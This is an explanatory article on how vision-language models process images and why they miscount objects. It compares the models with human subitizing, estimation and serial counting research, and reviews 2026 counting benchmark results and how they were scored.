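# Why vision-language models miscount objects, and what uneven competence means for oversight

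## How does a vision-language model turn an image into a number?

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. People use such models to read charts, transcribe documents, describe photographs and solve geometry problems from a picture of the page. In November 2026, the best model got 92.8% of the counts right on the photographs in the *Object Counting Benchmark*, a test run by Roboflow, a company that sells computer-vision tools. But models still miscount the objects in some pictures that a child would find easy, and their skill at tasks that seem harder than counting is a poor guide to which pictures they will get wrong.

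Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026), in *From Seeing to Reporting*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6.1 a computer-generated picture of 173 small shapes of five kinds. They asked it to list the kind and position of every shape and to give the number of each kind. The list was perfect, with 173 entries that each matched a different shape of the right kind to within 20 pixels, but the counts in the same answer added up to 188. Across 50 such pictures, GPT-6.1 wrote 20 perfect lists and gave wrong counts with 19 of them. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote 39 perfect lists and gave wrong counts with all of them. For every perfect list, a line of code that counted the entries of each kind would have given the right totals.

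Following an image through a model makes it less strange that the model can locate every shape and still get the total wrong. Qwen3-VL, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Alibaba released in 2025, is a good example because Alibaba has published its design in detail, although newer models outperform it.

### From pixels to visual tokens

The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Alibaba's Qwen Team, 2025) describes a model with three parts: a vision encoder, a connector (called a "merger" in the report) and a large language model. Suppose the model is given an 896 by 896 pixel photograph of ten apples on a table and asked how many apples there are.

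The encoder cuts the photograph into a 56-by-56 grid of square patches, each 16 pixels on a side, for a total of 3,136 patches. It turns each patch into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) explains that in encoders of this type, a mechanism called self-attention lets each vector draw on all the others. A vector that began as a description of 256 reddish pixels can therefore come to encode that those pixels lie on the edge of something round. The encoder also adds information about each patch's position, because a plain sequence of vectors would lose the layout of the grid.

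Next the connector takes the vectors in blocks of two by two. A small neural network compresses each block into a single vector of the length that the language model works with. This vector is a visual token, and it stands for a square of 32×32 pixels. For an image H pixels high and W pixels wide, *VTCBench* (2025) gives the number of visual tokens as

N = (H × W) / (16 × 16 × 4)

which comes to 784 for the apples. The number grows with the image, so a photograph of 1,920×1,080 pixels yields about 2,000. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) traces this flexible design back to Qwen2-VL, two versions earlier; the first Qwen-VL resized every image to one fixed size.

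Google's Gemma 3 cuts the same 896×896 image into 4,096 patches of 14×14 pixels, then averages them down to 256 visual tokens, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). Each token covers 56×56 pixels, about three times the area of a Qwen3-VL token. A finer grid keeps more detail but lengthens the sequence and requires more computation. Qwen3-VL also passes on detail without lengthening the sequence. It takes features from three levels of the encoder, turns them into extra vectors and adds these to the first three layers of the language model.

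The grid doesn't follow the edges of objects, so the number of tokens doesn't indicate the number of objects. An apple 160 pixels across covers some 20 to 25 tokens, while a single token could hold nine lentils of 10 pixels each. *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (Pang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem when testing Qwen3-VL by using images of a Go board in which each stone was exactly 32 pixels wide and aligned with the grid, so that it filled one token. Objects in photographs don't line up this way. Small size alone doesn't necessarily stop a model from identifying objects, though. Every shape in the pictures that Shi and colleagues used was less than one and a half tokens across, and GPT-6.1 and Sonnet 5.5 still listed nearly all of them.

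### From visual tokens to a written number

The language model receives the visual tokens and the question as one sequence. (The question also consists of tokens, which in text are words or pieces of words.) From this sequence the model computes a probability for every text token it could write next. It writes one of them, usually a likely one, adds it to the sequence and computes again. With V for the visual tokens, q for the question and y₁, y₂ and so on for the tokens of the answer, the probability of a whole answer is

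p(y₁ | V, q) × p(y₂ | V, q, y₁) × p(y₃ | V, q, y₁, y₂) × …

If the model answers "10", that is because it calculated that "10" was a likely continuation. The same calculation would have produced "red" if the question had been about the colour of the apples.

No component along this path is a dedicated counter. None is designed to keep a running total or to mark which objects have already been counted. An object detector, which Roboflow's *Claude Fable 5 for Vision* (2026) recommends for counting, draws a box around each object, and ordinary code then counts the boxes. A vision-language model might learn something that works like a counter, but it would have to do so in the same layers that handle colours, captions and everything else, and from examples. The Qwen Team supplied three types of examples, in which the model gives a number directly, draws boxes around the objects first, or marks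 them with points first. Late in training, the team also added pictures with counter-intuitive counts so that the model would stop answering from what it already knew about such objects.

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Since every written token feeds into the next step, a model can use this text to list the apples and keep a tally. In *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning*, Budny, Ghods and colleagues (2025) point out that these steps are written words, not new looks at the image. A person who is unsure about the apples at the back can look at them again, but a model without a tool for cropping or zooming keeps working from the same 784 visual tokens.

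### What a correct count requires

Counting the apples correctly involves at least four sub-tasks. The model has to find all the apples, including the half-hidden one, and leave out the tomato. It has to tell touching apples apart, which researchers call individuation. It then has to count each apple once and state the total.

In *Give the Model a Finger*, Jia, Geng and colleagues (2026) checked these sub-tasks separately, using a method based on the principles that the psychologists Rochel Gelman and C. R. Gallistel drew up in 1978 to describe how children count. They let models place numbered tags on a photograph and compared the tags with the known position of every object. An object without a tag is an omission, a second tag on the same object is a duplicate, and a tag on nothing is a phantom. The fourth possible error is an announced total that differs from the number of tags. Google's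 Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, shown 25 apples, tagged 24 of them once each and answered 24, so it missed an apple but reported its own tags correctly. GPT-6.1 found and separated all of the 173 shapes but gave the wrong total. Someone who sees only the final number can't tell these two failures apart, and may not notice a failure at all, since a model that skips one apple and counts another twice will still answer 25.

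The list of sub-tasks describes how to count properly, but a model may instead go straight from the general look of the picture to a plausible number, much as a person guesses the size of a crowd. Pang and colleagues allow for this by dividing the task into individuating objects, estimating how large the quantity is, and turning that estimate into a number word.

One way to find out which sub-task failed is to have the model transcribe the image before it answers. Liu (2026), *Seeing vs. Counting*, did this with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on counting questions about diagrams, and the transcription was flawless in 115 of the 144 wrong answers. These questions were much harder than counting apples, however. One asked how many different routes lead from one corner of a network to the opposite corner, so a model could read every line correctly and still have most of the problem left to solve.

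Researchers can also train a small classifier, called a probe, to read information from the model's internal activations, the numbers its layers pass to one another. El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026), in *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, trained one probe to read the true count, one to read the count the model was about to give, and one to predict whether that answer would be wrong. The first probe often succeeded on pictures where the model failed, which means that information about the right number was present but the model's answer did not reflect it. A successful probe does not by itself show that the model uses the information.

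### How researchers score a count

Most studies report exact-match accuracy, the share of answers that equal the true count. Many add the mean absolute error, which is the average distance between the answer and the true count, whichever direction the error takes:

mean absolute error = (1/n) × Σ |answer − true count|

where n is the number of pictures. A model that answers 9 when there are 10 apples scores zero on exact match for that picture, and its absolute error is one. Had it answered 40, it would also have scored zero on exact match, but with an absolute error of 30. The two measures can rank models in opposite orders, as in this invented example:

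| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answer for 10 apples | 9 | 10 |
| Answer for 20 apples | 19 | 20 |
| Answer for 30 apples | 29 | 60 |
| Exact-match accuracy | 0% | 67% |
| Mean absolute error | 1 | 10 |

Which model is better depends on the job. A pharmacist checking a blister pack needs the exact number of capsules, so Model A would be no use. Model A would work well for estimating attendance from a photograph, while Model B could be badly misleading. Mean absolute error also has a weakness, because it treats a miss of one as equally serious whether there were three objects or three hundred.

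Near misses are common enough to matter. *Counting Circuits* (2026) gives figures for LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older open model, on a set of real photographs.

The model counted correctly on 42% of the photographs and was off by one on about another 18%. Its mean absolute error was 1.38. After extra training on synthetic counting tasks, it counted correctly on 48%, and its mean absolute error fell to 1.15.

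Scores also depend on what the grader accepts as an answer. Roboflow publishes two scores for each model. For one, another AI model judges whether the answer gives the right count. The other credits only answers that contain exactly one whole number, equal to the true count. One model in the November 2026 table scored 79.3% under the first method and 35.1% under the second. It counted equally well in both cases, but it tended to explain its answers, which can introduce other numbers.

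Uneven competence, or jaggedness, means performing well on some tasks while failing at others that look similar or easier. For example, the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL scored 83.8% on MathVista, a set of mathematical problems posed with pictures, in the Qwen Team's own tests. But when Pang and colleagues showed it small Go boards and asked it to count the black stones, its accuracy dropped sharply above five stones and was close to zero by fifteen.

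## How do people count what they see?

People judge how many things they see in three ways. Someone who glances at three apples knows at once that there are three, which psychologists call subitizing. A glance at thirty apples gives only a rough idea of the number, which is called numerical estimation. To find the exact number, a person has to attend to the apples one after another and keep track of those already counted, which is called serial enumeration, or counting in the everyday sense.

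The three methods differ in speed, in the errors they produce and in how much attention and memory they need. Psychologists can therefore often tell from response times and errors which method a person used, and some researchers now look for the same patterns in AI models' answers.

### Recognising a few items at a glance

The economist William Stanley Jevons published the first well-known experiment on the subject in 1871. He threw handfuls of black beans into a cardboard box, glanced at them, guessed how many there were, and then counted them. He did this more than 1,000 times, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Human Brain Perceives Small Numbers Better* (2023). He was always right with four beans or fewer but often wrong with five or more. His guesses for larger numbers were still good on average, and *Aging and Visual Counting* puts his errors at about 12% of the number of beans.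 Jevons tested only himself, but later experiments with many people found a similar change at around four.

The word "subitizing", from the Latin for "suddenly", dates from 1949. Kaufman, Lord, Reese and Volkmann studied how people report the number of items in a collection they see too briefly to count. *Over-Specification of Small Cardinalities in Referential Communication* explains that the researchers used "subitizing" for the immediate grasp of small sets and "estimation" for the less accurate judgement of large ones.

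George Mandler and Billie Jo Shebo (1982) proposed that people answer quickly for one to three dots because they recognize familiar patterns, such as the triangle that three dots usually form. They thought people count four to about six dots in their heads and estimate larger numbers. When the dots were visible only briefly, response times stopped rising at about eight dots while errors kept increasing, as one would expect if people had switched from counting to estimating.

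Researchers don't agree on exactly where subitizing ends. Kaufman and colleagues put the limit at six items and Mandler and Shebo at three, according to *Numerical Cognition after Brain Injury*. The limit also varies between people and experiments, and four is a convenient middle value.

Response times show the change most clearly. Trick and Pylyshyn (1994), in *Why are small and large numbers enumerated differently*, reported that each additional item adds 40 to 100 milliseconds when there are fewer than four, and 250 to 350 milliseconds when there are more. At those rates, counting nine apples takes 1.25 to 1.75 seconds longer than recognising four. Other summaries give slightly different figures, but in all of them each item beyond the first four adds several times as much time as an item within them.

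Subitizing still takes some time. *Enumerating the forest before the trees* varied how long people could effectively see a display, and worked out how much viewing time they needed to be right 75% of the time. They needed 32 milliseconds for one item, 73 for two, 110 for three and 209 for four.

Trick and Pylyshyn proposed a mechanism that would explain both the speed and the limit. In their theory, the visual system has a small set of pointers, called FINSTs (short for "fingers of instantiation"). Each pointer attaches to one item and stays on it, and all of them can attach at the same time. The pointers therefore individuate the items before the person attends to any one of them. With three apples, three pointers are in use, and the person only needs to match that quantity to a word. With seven apples, the pointers run out, and the person has to move their attention from place to place.

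The theory predicts that subitizing should fail when a person needs attention just to work out which items to include, and Trick and Pylyshyn reported that it does. For example, picking out red vertical bars from a mixture of red horizontal and green vertical ones requires combining colour and orientation at each location, and people lose their usual advantage with small numbers in such tasks. In a cueing experiment, Trick and Pylyshyn (1994) varied where people were attending when the items appeared. When this affected response times, the effect was larger for five or more items than for one to four.

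### Estimating larger numbers

Estimation doesn't require language. Human infants, monkeys, crows, fish and bees can all do it. Quanta Magazine gives examples of why it is useful: a lion has to judge how many rivals it faces, and a guppy is safer in a larger shoal.

The errors follow Weber's law, a regularity that also applies to judgements of weight, brightness and many other quantities. For number, it means that the spread of a person's estimates grows in proportion to the true number:

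standard deviation = w × n

Here n is the true number and w is a constant called the Weber fraction. Telling 20 dots from 24 is about as hard as telling 10 from 12, because the ratio is the same.

Suppose that w is 0.15. Estimates of 20 apples will have a standard deviation of 3, so about two thirds of them will fall between 17 and 23. If the estimates follow a bell curve centred on the true number, and the person rounds to the nearest whole number, the chance of being exactly right is

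P(exactly right) = 2Φ(0.5 / (w × n)) − 1

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve. The formula gives these values:

| True number | Standard deviation | Chance of being exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 | 90% |
| 3 | 0.45 | 73% |
| 4 | 0.6 | 60% |
| 5 | 0.75 | 50% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 26% |
| 20 | 3 | 13% |
| 100 | 15 | 3% |

A person like this is proportionally as precise at 100 objects as at 5, but their exact-match accuracy falls from 50% at 5 to 3% at 100. A steep fall in that score therefore doesn't by itself mean that anything has broken down at larger numbers.

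The Weber fraction is smaller when people have longer to look. In *Limited Information-Processing Capacity in Vision Explains Number Psychophysics* (Cheyette, Wu and Piantadosi, 2024), 100 people saw grids containing 1 to 15 grey squares and were asked to type the number. Fitting Weber's law to their answers gave fractions of 0.29 when the grid was visible for 50 milliseconds, 0.24 at 150 and 0.15 at 450. People also tended to underestimate the larger numbers, though less so when they had longer to look.

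Weber's law seems to have an upper limit too. When items are so numerous that they merge into a cluttered mass, the smallest difference people can detect grows with the square root of the number, according to *Distinct Neural Signatures for Very Small and Very Large Numerosities* (Fornaciai and Park, 2017). Going from 100 dots to 400 would double that difference, whereas under Weber's law it would quadruple.

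### Counting one by one

Serial enumeration is the only one of the three methods that can give an exact answer for a large set, but it is slow. Each item beyond four adds about as much time as an adult takes to say the next number when counting aloud as fast as possible, according to *Task-irrelevant spatial dividers facilitate counting and numerosity estimation*. This suggests that counting speed may depend largely on how fast people can go through the number words, even silently.

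Saying the words is only part of the job. Imagine twelve identical coins scattered on a table. The person has to move their attention to a coin, say a number, and then move to a coin that they haven't counted yet. Nothing about the coins shows which ones those are. So the person has to remember two things, the running total and the set of coins already counted, and can lose one without the other. After an interruption, someone may know that they had reached seven and have no idea which seven coins they had counted. Returning to a coin makes the total too high and skipping one makes it too low. (These are the duplicates and omissions that Jia and colleagues recorded when models placed numbered tags on photographs.)

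People reduce the load on memory in many ways when they count. With coins on a table, they can work from left to right, so they only have to remember the position that separates the counted coins from the rest. They can also touch each coin as they count it, or slide it to the other side of the table so they don't have to remember which ones they have counted. In a photograph, they can cross items out with a pen. *Task-irrelevant spatial dividers* reports that people count more easily when lines divide up the display, even if the lines have nothing to do with the task.

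*Groupitizing* reports that, even without time to count, people estimate the number of items more precisely when more than four items form clusters than when they are scattered at random. Someone who sees three clusters of four can recognise the three and the four, then multiply.

### What children have to learn

There are five principles in Gelman and Gallistel's account of correct counting:

- Each item gets one number word, and no item gets two (the one-to-one principle).
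- The words always come in the same order (stable order).
- The last word gives the number of items in the whole set (the cardinal principle).
- Any collection of things can be counted, whatever they are (abstraction).
- It makes no difference which item comes first (order irrelevance).

Young children often learn to recite the number words well before they understand the cardinal principle, which is that the last number in a count tells how many objects there are. A child may point to five toys while saying "one, two, three, four, five", and then start counting again when asked how many there are.

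Psychologists use a test called "give me N" to find out what a child understands about numbers. The experimenter puts out a pile of small toys and asks for one of them, then two, then three and so on. A one-knower hands over one toy when asked for one, but grabs a handful when asked for any larger number. A two-knower can also reliably give two, and doesn't give two when asked for three or four. Three-knowers and four-knowers follow the same pattern.

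Testolin, Hou and Zorzi (2024), who used the scale to grade AI models in *Visual Enumeration is Challenging for Large-scale Generative AI*, note that children typically go from being four-knowers straight to being "cardinal-principle knowers", without first becoming five-knowers or six-knowers. Cardinal-principle knowers understand how counting works and can apply it to any number they have a word for. Children who are still one-knowers are typically under three years old.

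This sequence may end at four because of the limit of subitizing. Children may learn the first few number words by attaching them to quantities they can already recognise, and need the counting procedure for the rest. But recognising a quantity and naming it are partly separate skills, even in children who can count. *The Development of Subitizing in Bilingual Children* tested cardinal-principle knowers who spoke English and either Spanish or German. The children saw one to four items flashed on a screen and named the number in each language. They were more accurate in the language they had practised counting in more. Their vision was the same in both languages, so the difference must lie in how well they had linked the quantities to the words.

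### Is subitizing a separate process?

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether the change at around four reflects two mechanisms or one. Trick and Pylyshyn's pointer theory is a two-mechanism view. On the one-mechanism view, people estimate every number in the same way but are less likely to make mistakes when the number is small.

In the early 1990s, J. D. Balakrishnan and F. Gregory Ashby challenged the evidence from response times. Their statistical analysis found no sharp break in the data. Each added item increased the mental effort required, below four items as well as above. Graphs of average times seem to show two straight lines, a shallow one up to about four items and a steep one after that, but a curve that gradually becomes steeper can look like two lines if the points are few and noisy.

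However, people's accuracy is hard to explain with a single mechanism that follows Weber's law for all numbers. In the table above, someone with a Weber fraction of 0.15 is exactly right only 60% of the time with four items, whereas people who get a good look are right nearly every time. Being right 99% of the time with four items would take a Weber fraction of about 0.05, and with that fraction people would also be right about 85% of the time with seven.

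How precisely people handle small numbers depends on the task, though. *Distinct Cerebral Pathways for Object Identity and Number in Human Infants* describes an experiment by Cordes and colleagues in which adults had to tap a given number of times without counting. The number of taps varied even when the target was small, and the variation followed Weber's law for small and large numbers alike. So the system that handles large numbers can apparently handle small ones too. This doesn't rule out a second, more precise system for things people can see all at once.

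#### One mechanism with limited capacity

Samuel Cheyette and Steven Piantadosi proposed a more sophisticated single-mechanism account in 2020. They assumed that the mind can process only a limited amount of information about number and uses that capacity to minimize its errors. How often people need to represent a number n is roughly proportional to 1/n², so they need seven about one forty-ninth as often as one. The mind therefore does best by representing small numbers exactly and large numbers approximately. In their account, a single process produces both subitizing and Weber's law, with a fairly abrupt change where the capacity runs out.

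That account did not explain how the mind gets a number from an image. Cheyette and colleagues addressed this in 2024 by applying the same reasoning to memory for locations. In their model, the visual system tries to record where the objects are, and a person's sense of number comes from adding up those records. Larger sets are harder because they can be arranged in more ways. On the 49-square grid used in the experiments, one grey square has 49 possible positions, while four have 211,876 possible arrangements.

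The prior probability of any particular arrangement s of n squares, out of M squares in all, is

P(s) ∝ 1 / (n² × C(M, n))

where C(M, n) is the number of ways to choose n squares from M. Recording an arrangement exactly takes −log₂ P(s) bits of information. For the 49-square grid, this works out as follows:

| Grey squares | Possible arrangements | Bits needed to record one exactly |
|---|---|---|
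| 1 | 49 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 1,176 | 12.9 |
| 3 | 18,424 | 18.0 |
| 4 | 211,876 | 22.4 |
| 5 | 1,906,884 | 26.2 |
| 6 | 13,983,816 | 29.6 |

From people's answers in the number task, Cheyette and colleagues estimated a capacity of 19.2 bits when the grid was visible for 50 milliseconds, 23.4 bits at 150 milliseconds and 28.5 bits at 450 milliseconds. The table shows that with these capacities the model, which has no built-in limit of four, can be exact up to three squares at the shortest exposure, four at the middle one and five at the longest.

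The stronger evidence comes from a task that didn't involve number. A different group of 100 people saw the same kind of grid, then a burst of visual noise, then the grid again with one square changed, and had to click on that square. Knowing how many squares were grey didn't help, because people knew in advance whether a square would appear or disappear. The capacities estimated from this task were 17.9, 22.5 and 28.3 bits, all within 10% of those from the number task. In a third experiment, the same people did both tasks, and those who were good at one tended to be good at the other. The model also fitted the number estimates much better than Weber's law alone did, but at 50 milliseconds people made more errors on small sets than it predicted.

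Other researchers dispute the link with visual memory. *On the functional independence of numerical acuity and visual working memory* argues for treating the two as separate systems, but acknowledges that brain imaging finds both in the same region, the intraparietal sulcus. That overlap is weak evidence either way, since one region can contain different groups of cells. Findings on viewing time also conflict. In *Enumerating the forest before the trees*, people were right about 80% of the time in an estimation task however long the display was effectively visible, whereas Cheyette and colleagues found that longer viewing made estimates more precise.

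#### The role of attention

If subitizing happens before attention, as Trick and Pylyshyn argued, then distracting people should not affect it much. Vetter, Butterworth and Bahrami (2008), in *Modulating Attentional Load Affects Numerosity Estimation*, tested this by having people judge numbers while doing a second task of varying difficulty. A harder second task made people much worse at judging small numbers, and also worse at judging larger ones. Vetter and colleagues took this as support for a single mechanism that needs attention at every size.

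Henry Railo and colleagues (2008) made items appear unexpectedly while people were comparing the lengths of lines. With so little attention on the items, people could report only one or two. Their accuracy improved considerably when they were free to attend to the items.

These results seriously undermine the claim that subitizing needs no attention, but they are weaker evidence against the idea of two mechanisms. *Groupitizing* describes experiments in which distraction reduced the precision of small-number judgements to the level usual for large numbers. This would happen if a single mechanism were short of capacity. It would also happen if estimation worked at every size and a second mechanism, which depends on attention, normally made judgements of small sets more precise.

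#### Evidence from the brain

Brain imaging has given mixed results. *Topographic numerosity maps cover subitizing and estimation ranges* found that the same regions of the cortex responded when people viewed sets of 1 to 7 items and sets of 1 to 64. Fornaciai and Park recorded electrical activity from the scalp and found different patterns for very small and very large sets. But they compared one to four items with dense arrays, so their result is limited evidence about what happens between four and five items.

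Esther Kutter and colleagues (2023) studied that boundary in single neurons. Their 17 participants were epilepsy patients whose doctors had already placed electrodes in their brains to prepare for surgery. According to the University of Bonn, the patients saw dots on a screen for half a second and said whether the number was even or odd. This is a demanding test of exactness, since an estimate that is off by one always gives the wrong answer. The patients made almost no mistakes with up to four dots, and more as the number rose.

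The researchers recorded from 801 neurons while the patients saw between one and nine dots. Some neurons responded most strongly to a particular number. Those tuned to a larger number, such as seven, also responded to six and eight, and their responses became less precise as the number increased. Those tuned to four or less were much more selective, and about equally precise for one, two, three and four. The researchers think inhibition explains the difference: when the neurons for three are active, they suppress the neurons for two and four. They found no sign of this suppression for larger numbers.

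Andreas Nieder, who led the study with Florian Mormann, had previously believed in a single mechanism. "I had a hard time believing that there's really this dividing line," he said in a news article that Scientific American (2023) republished, but he added that he had to accept it because of the data. He now suspects that the sharpening mechanism works only when people pay attention, which would reconcile his results with the distraction experiments.

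Piantadosi accepts that small and large numbers have different neural signatures, but he doesn't think this settles the matter, because one process can produce two signatures, as his own model does in behaviour. Another difficulty is that the electrodes were in the medial temporal lobe, which is involved in memory, while most number neurons in monkeys are in the parietal and prefrontal cortex. The neurologist Pedro Pinheiro-Chagas suggested to Quanta Magazine that the cells might represent the concept of "three", just as other cells in the region respond to a particular famous person. In that case the recordings would show what happens after the brain has worked out the number, and the sharp boundary could have arisen at an earlier stage.

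*Kicking the mental number line* still treats the question as open and notes that several studies found no clear boundary between small and large numbers. Nieder hopes to look for one in monkeys. His earlier animal experiments could not have revealed one because they only used numbers up to five.

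## How well do current models count?

In late 2026, the best vision-language models give the right count for about nine in ten everyday photographs. Most models do considerably worse. In a comparison published in September, the best model scored 11 points below people.

### Everyday photographs

The nine-in-ten figure comes from Roboflow's counting benchmark, a set of everyday and industrial photographs with a question about each. Models have to count, for example, the workers standing or kneeling on the rebar grid inside an excavated pit (8), the intact capsules in a blister pack (22), the packets of M&M's in a machine (22), and the screws in the plastic bin with a particular label (6). Some questions require more than counting, so a model that misreads the bin's label can count the screws in the next bin correctly and still get the answer wrong.

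Roboflow now runs each model three times at each of two levels of reasoning effort, low and high, and averages the runs. It has yet to re-run some older models. These are some of the results from 19 November 2026:

| Model (developer) | Effort | Average score | Range over three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | High | 92.8% | 91.9–94.6% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | Low | 92.3% | 91.9–93.2% |
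| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | High | 90.1% | 87.8–91.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | Low | 90.1% | 89.2–91.9% |
| Qwen4 Max (Alibaba) | High | 80.6% | 79.7–81.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot) | Low | 56.8% | One run only |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Vision Exp (DeepSeek) | Low | 46.0% | One run only |

The full table has 114 entries, each for one model at one level of effort. Of these, 28 are above 80%, 72 are between 50% and 80%, and 14 are below 50%, with the lowest at 14.4%.

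Roboflow doesn't state how many photographs its benchmark uses, but the number is almost certainly 74. Single runs score 90.5%, 91.9%, 93.2% or 94.6%, never in between, and these percentages correspond to 67, 68, 69 and 70 right answers out of 74. The other single-run scores fit the same pattern. Three runs therefore produce 222 answers. Fable 5.2 got 206 right and Gemini 4 Neon got 205, a difference too small to show that either is better.

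With only 74 photographs, the scores are also less certain than the ranges suggest. The ranges only show how much a model's results vary across repeated runs on the same photographs. If these were a random sample of the pictures in which people want objects counted, a 95% confidence interval for Fable 5.2's score would run from about 85% to 97%. The gap between 92% and 80% probably reflects a real difference in ability, but the order of the top few models could easily change with a different set of 74 photographs.

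Roboflow is also a vendor reporting the results of its own test. It sells tools for building object detectors, which compete with vision-language models for counting work, and it sells access to many of the models it ranks. These interests conflict with each other, and the benchmark doesn't obviously favour either.

### Judged and strict scores

An AI judge, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, graded the answers for the scores above. For most models, the strict score, which allows no number in the answer except the correct count, is the same or close. The widest gap is between 79.3% and 35.1%, or 98 of the 222 answers. An answer such as "4 in the top row and 4 in the bottom row, so 8" is correct but would fail the strict rule because it also includes the count for each row.

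The strict score can be very misleading. Between low and high effort, Fable 5.2's strict score rose 33 points, from 59.5% to 92.8%, while its score with the judge rose about 6 points, from 86.5% to 92.8%. Only those 6 points reflect better counting, and the rest of the strict gain came from a change in how the model worded its answers.

The judge makes mistakes too. Three entries have a higher strict score than judged score, which should be impossible, because any answer that passes the strict rule is correct. The judge must have rejected at least four correct answers across those entries, including two from Gemini 4 Carbon. Four answers hardly affect the overall results, but errors like these could change close rankings, such as Fable 5.2's one-answer lead over Gemini 4 Neon.

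### Counting compared with other visual skills

Roboflow doesn't report how well people do on its photographs. For a comparison with people, the best recent source is Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues (2026), in *Hard Vision, Easy Vision*, who tested six leading models on 55 benchmarks covering most of computer vision. They grouped the results into 34 skills, one of which is counting:

| Model | Counting score |
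|---|---|
| People | 94.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 82.7 |
| Qwen 3.8-Max (Alibaba) | 80.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 78.5 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | 76.1 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 74.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 69.6 |

Rasheed and colleagues don't specify which datasets make up the counting score. The most likely ones are PixMo-Count, CountQA and VLMsAreBiased, which appear next to one another in their list of benchmarks. VLMsAreBiased uses counterfactual images, in which familiar things are altered so that the usual answer is wrong, such as a five-legged dog. If it contributes to the score, 82.7 doesn't measure how well GPT-6 Astra counts in ordinary photographs.

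Even so, the figure is close to those on Roboflow's *GPT-6 Astra* page, which lists that model at 80.2% on counting at low effort and 81.1% at high effort. GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Fable 5 also finish in the same order in both tests. This agreement makes it less likely that either result is due to the particular pictures used.

Newer models have probably narrowed the gap with people. Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Neon score about 12 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Roboflow's photographs. But Rasheed and colleagues published their study in September, before either of the newer models came out, so it can't show how much of the gap remains.

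Counting is one of the skills on which models trail people, but it isn't the weakest. GPT-6 Astra had the best score of the six models on every skill in this table:

| Skill | GPT-6 Astra | People |
|---|---|---|
| Medical image questions | 86.0 | 45.5 |
| Mathematics problems with pictures | 92.5 | 78.7 |
| Reading documents and charts | 92.8 | 89.3 |
| Reading text in images | 98.1 | 98.0 |
| Spatial reasoning in two dimensions | 96.0 | 95.8 |
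| Telling similar things apart | 86.1 | 96.5 |
| Counting | 82.7 | 94.0 |
| Visual recognition | 77.0 | 98.9 |
| Microscopy and pathology | 23.8 | 82.0 |

The human scores in the right-hand column come from different groups of people, because Rasheed and colleagues took them from earlier reports on each benchmark. The rows also use different scoring methods. The pathology score, for example, gives rare cell types the same weight as common ones. Readers therefore can't conclude that the model is exactly four times as good at reading text as at pathology.

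Still, in the two medical rows, GPT-6 Astra scored almost twice as high as people on questions about medical images but less than a third as high on microscopy and pathology. Rasheed and colleagues observed that models could often find the cell nuclei in a tissue sample but had trouble telling the types apart. They conclude more broadly that models do best when interpreting a picture or reasoning about it, and worse when they have to measure or reproduce it precisely.

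Counting also seems to be partly separate from locating objects. Fable 5 scored 31.1 at drawing boxes around objects, against 89.1 for GPT-6 Astra, but Fable 5's counting score was only 13 points lower. Although the comparison is rough because the two tests used different pictures, it suggests that a model can often give the right number without being able to mark accurately where each object is.

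### How the scores improved

*Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten*, by Roni Paiss and colleagues (2023), was an early attempt to teach this kind of model to count. CLIP is an OpenAI model that scores how well a caption fits an image. Paiss and colleagues trained it to prefer the correct caption over one with the wrong number, such as a caption about six dogs for a picture of three. They also released CountBench, a counting test that goes up to ten objects.

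CountBench was a fairly gentle test. *countbenchqa lite*, a small set of questions in the same style, includes separate pictures of eight pairs of sunglasses, nine round icons and ten coins, all arranged so that viewers can see each one.

CountQA, which Tamarapalli, Grover and colleagues released in 2025, was much harder. It has more than 1,500 questions about real photographs in which the objects are crowded, surrounded by clutter or partly hidden. The best of the 15 models they tested answered 42.9% of the questions correctly, and accuracy fell as the number of objects rose. *UNICBench* (2026) extends such tests beyond pictures and treats counting across different kinds of input as a way to measure how close models come to human number sense.

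Scores rose quickly during 2026. Anthropic's models are the clearest example, because Roboflow tested three of them on the same task at the same low level of effort. Fable 5, released in June, scored 63.5%. It ranked 32nd of 63 models, although it ranked first at identifying what a picture shows, according to Roboflow's *Claude Fable 5* page. Fable 5.1 followed in September with 69.4%, according to Roboflow's *Claude Fable 5 vs Claude Fable 5.1*. Most of the improvement came in November with Fable 5.2, which scored 86.5% in Roboflow's *Vision Evals*.

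Google and OpenAI made similar progress. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, from February, scored 71.6% at low effort, compared with 92.3% for Gemini 4 Neon in November. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 88.3%, eight points more than GPT-6 Astra had two months earlier, at less than a sixth of the cost per photograph. Roboflow's results don't show what the companies changed.

Roboflow changed what its overall score measures in November, so earlier and later scores aren't comparable. Until mid-November, the score was the average of five tasks, one of which was counting. By 27 November, Roboflow was calculating it from new tests of object detection and text reading alone. Fable 5.1's overall score fell from 74.7% to 52.9%, although the model was the same.

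### General models and specialised counters

Engineers built neural networks specifically for counting long before vision-language models could count. Some detect each object and count the detections. Others estimate how densely objects fill each part of the image and add up the estimates. *Assessing the Visual Enumeration Abilities of Specialized Counting Architectures and Vision-Language Models* (Hou, Mi and colleagues, 2025) compared three specialised networks with four general models from 2025. The specialised networks were PseCo and TFOC, which detect objects, and T2ICount, which estimates a total.

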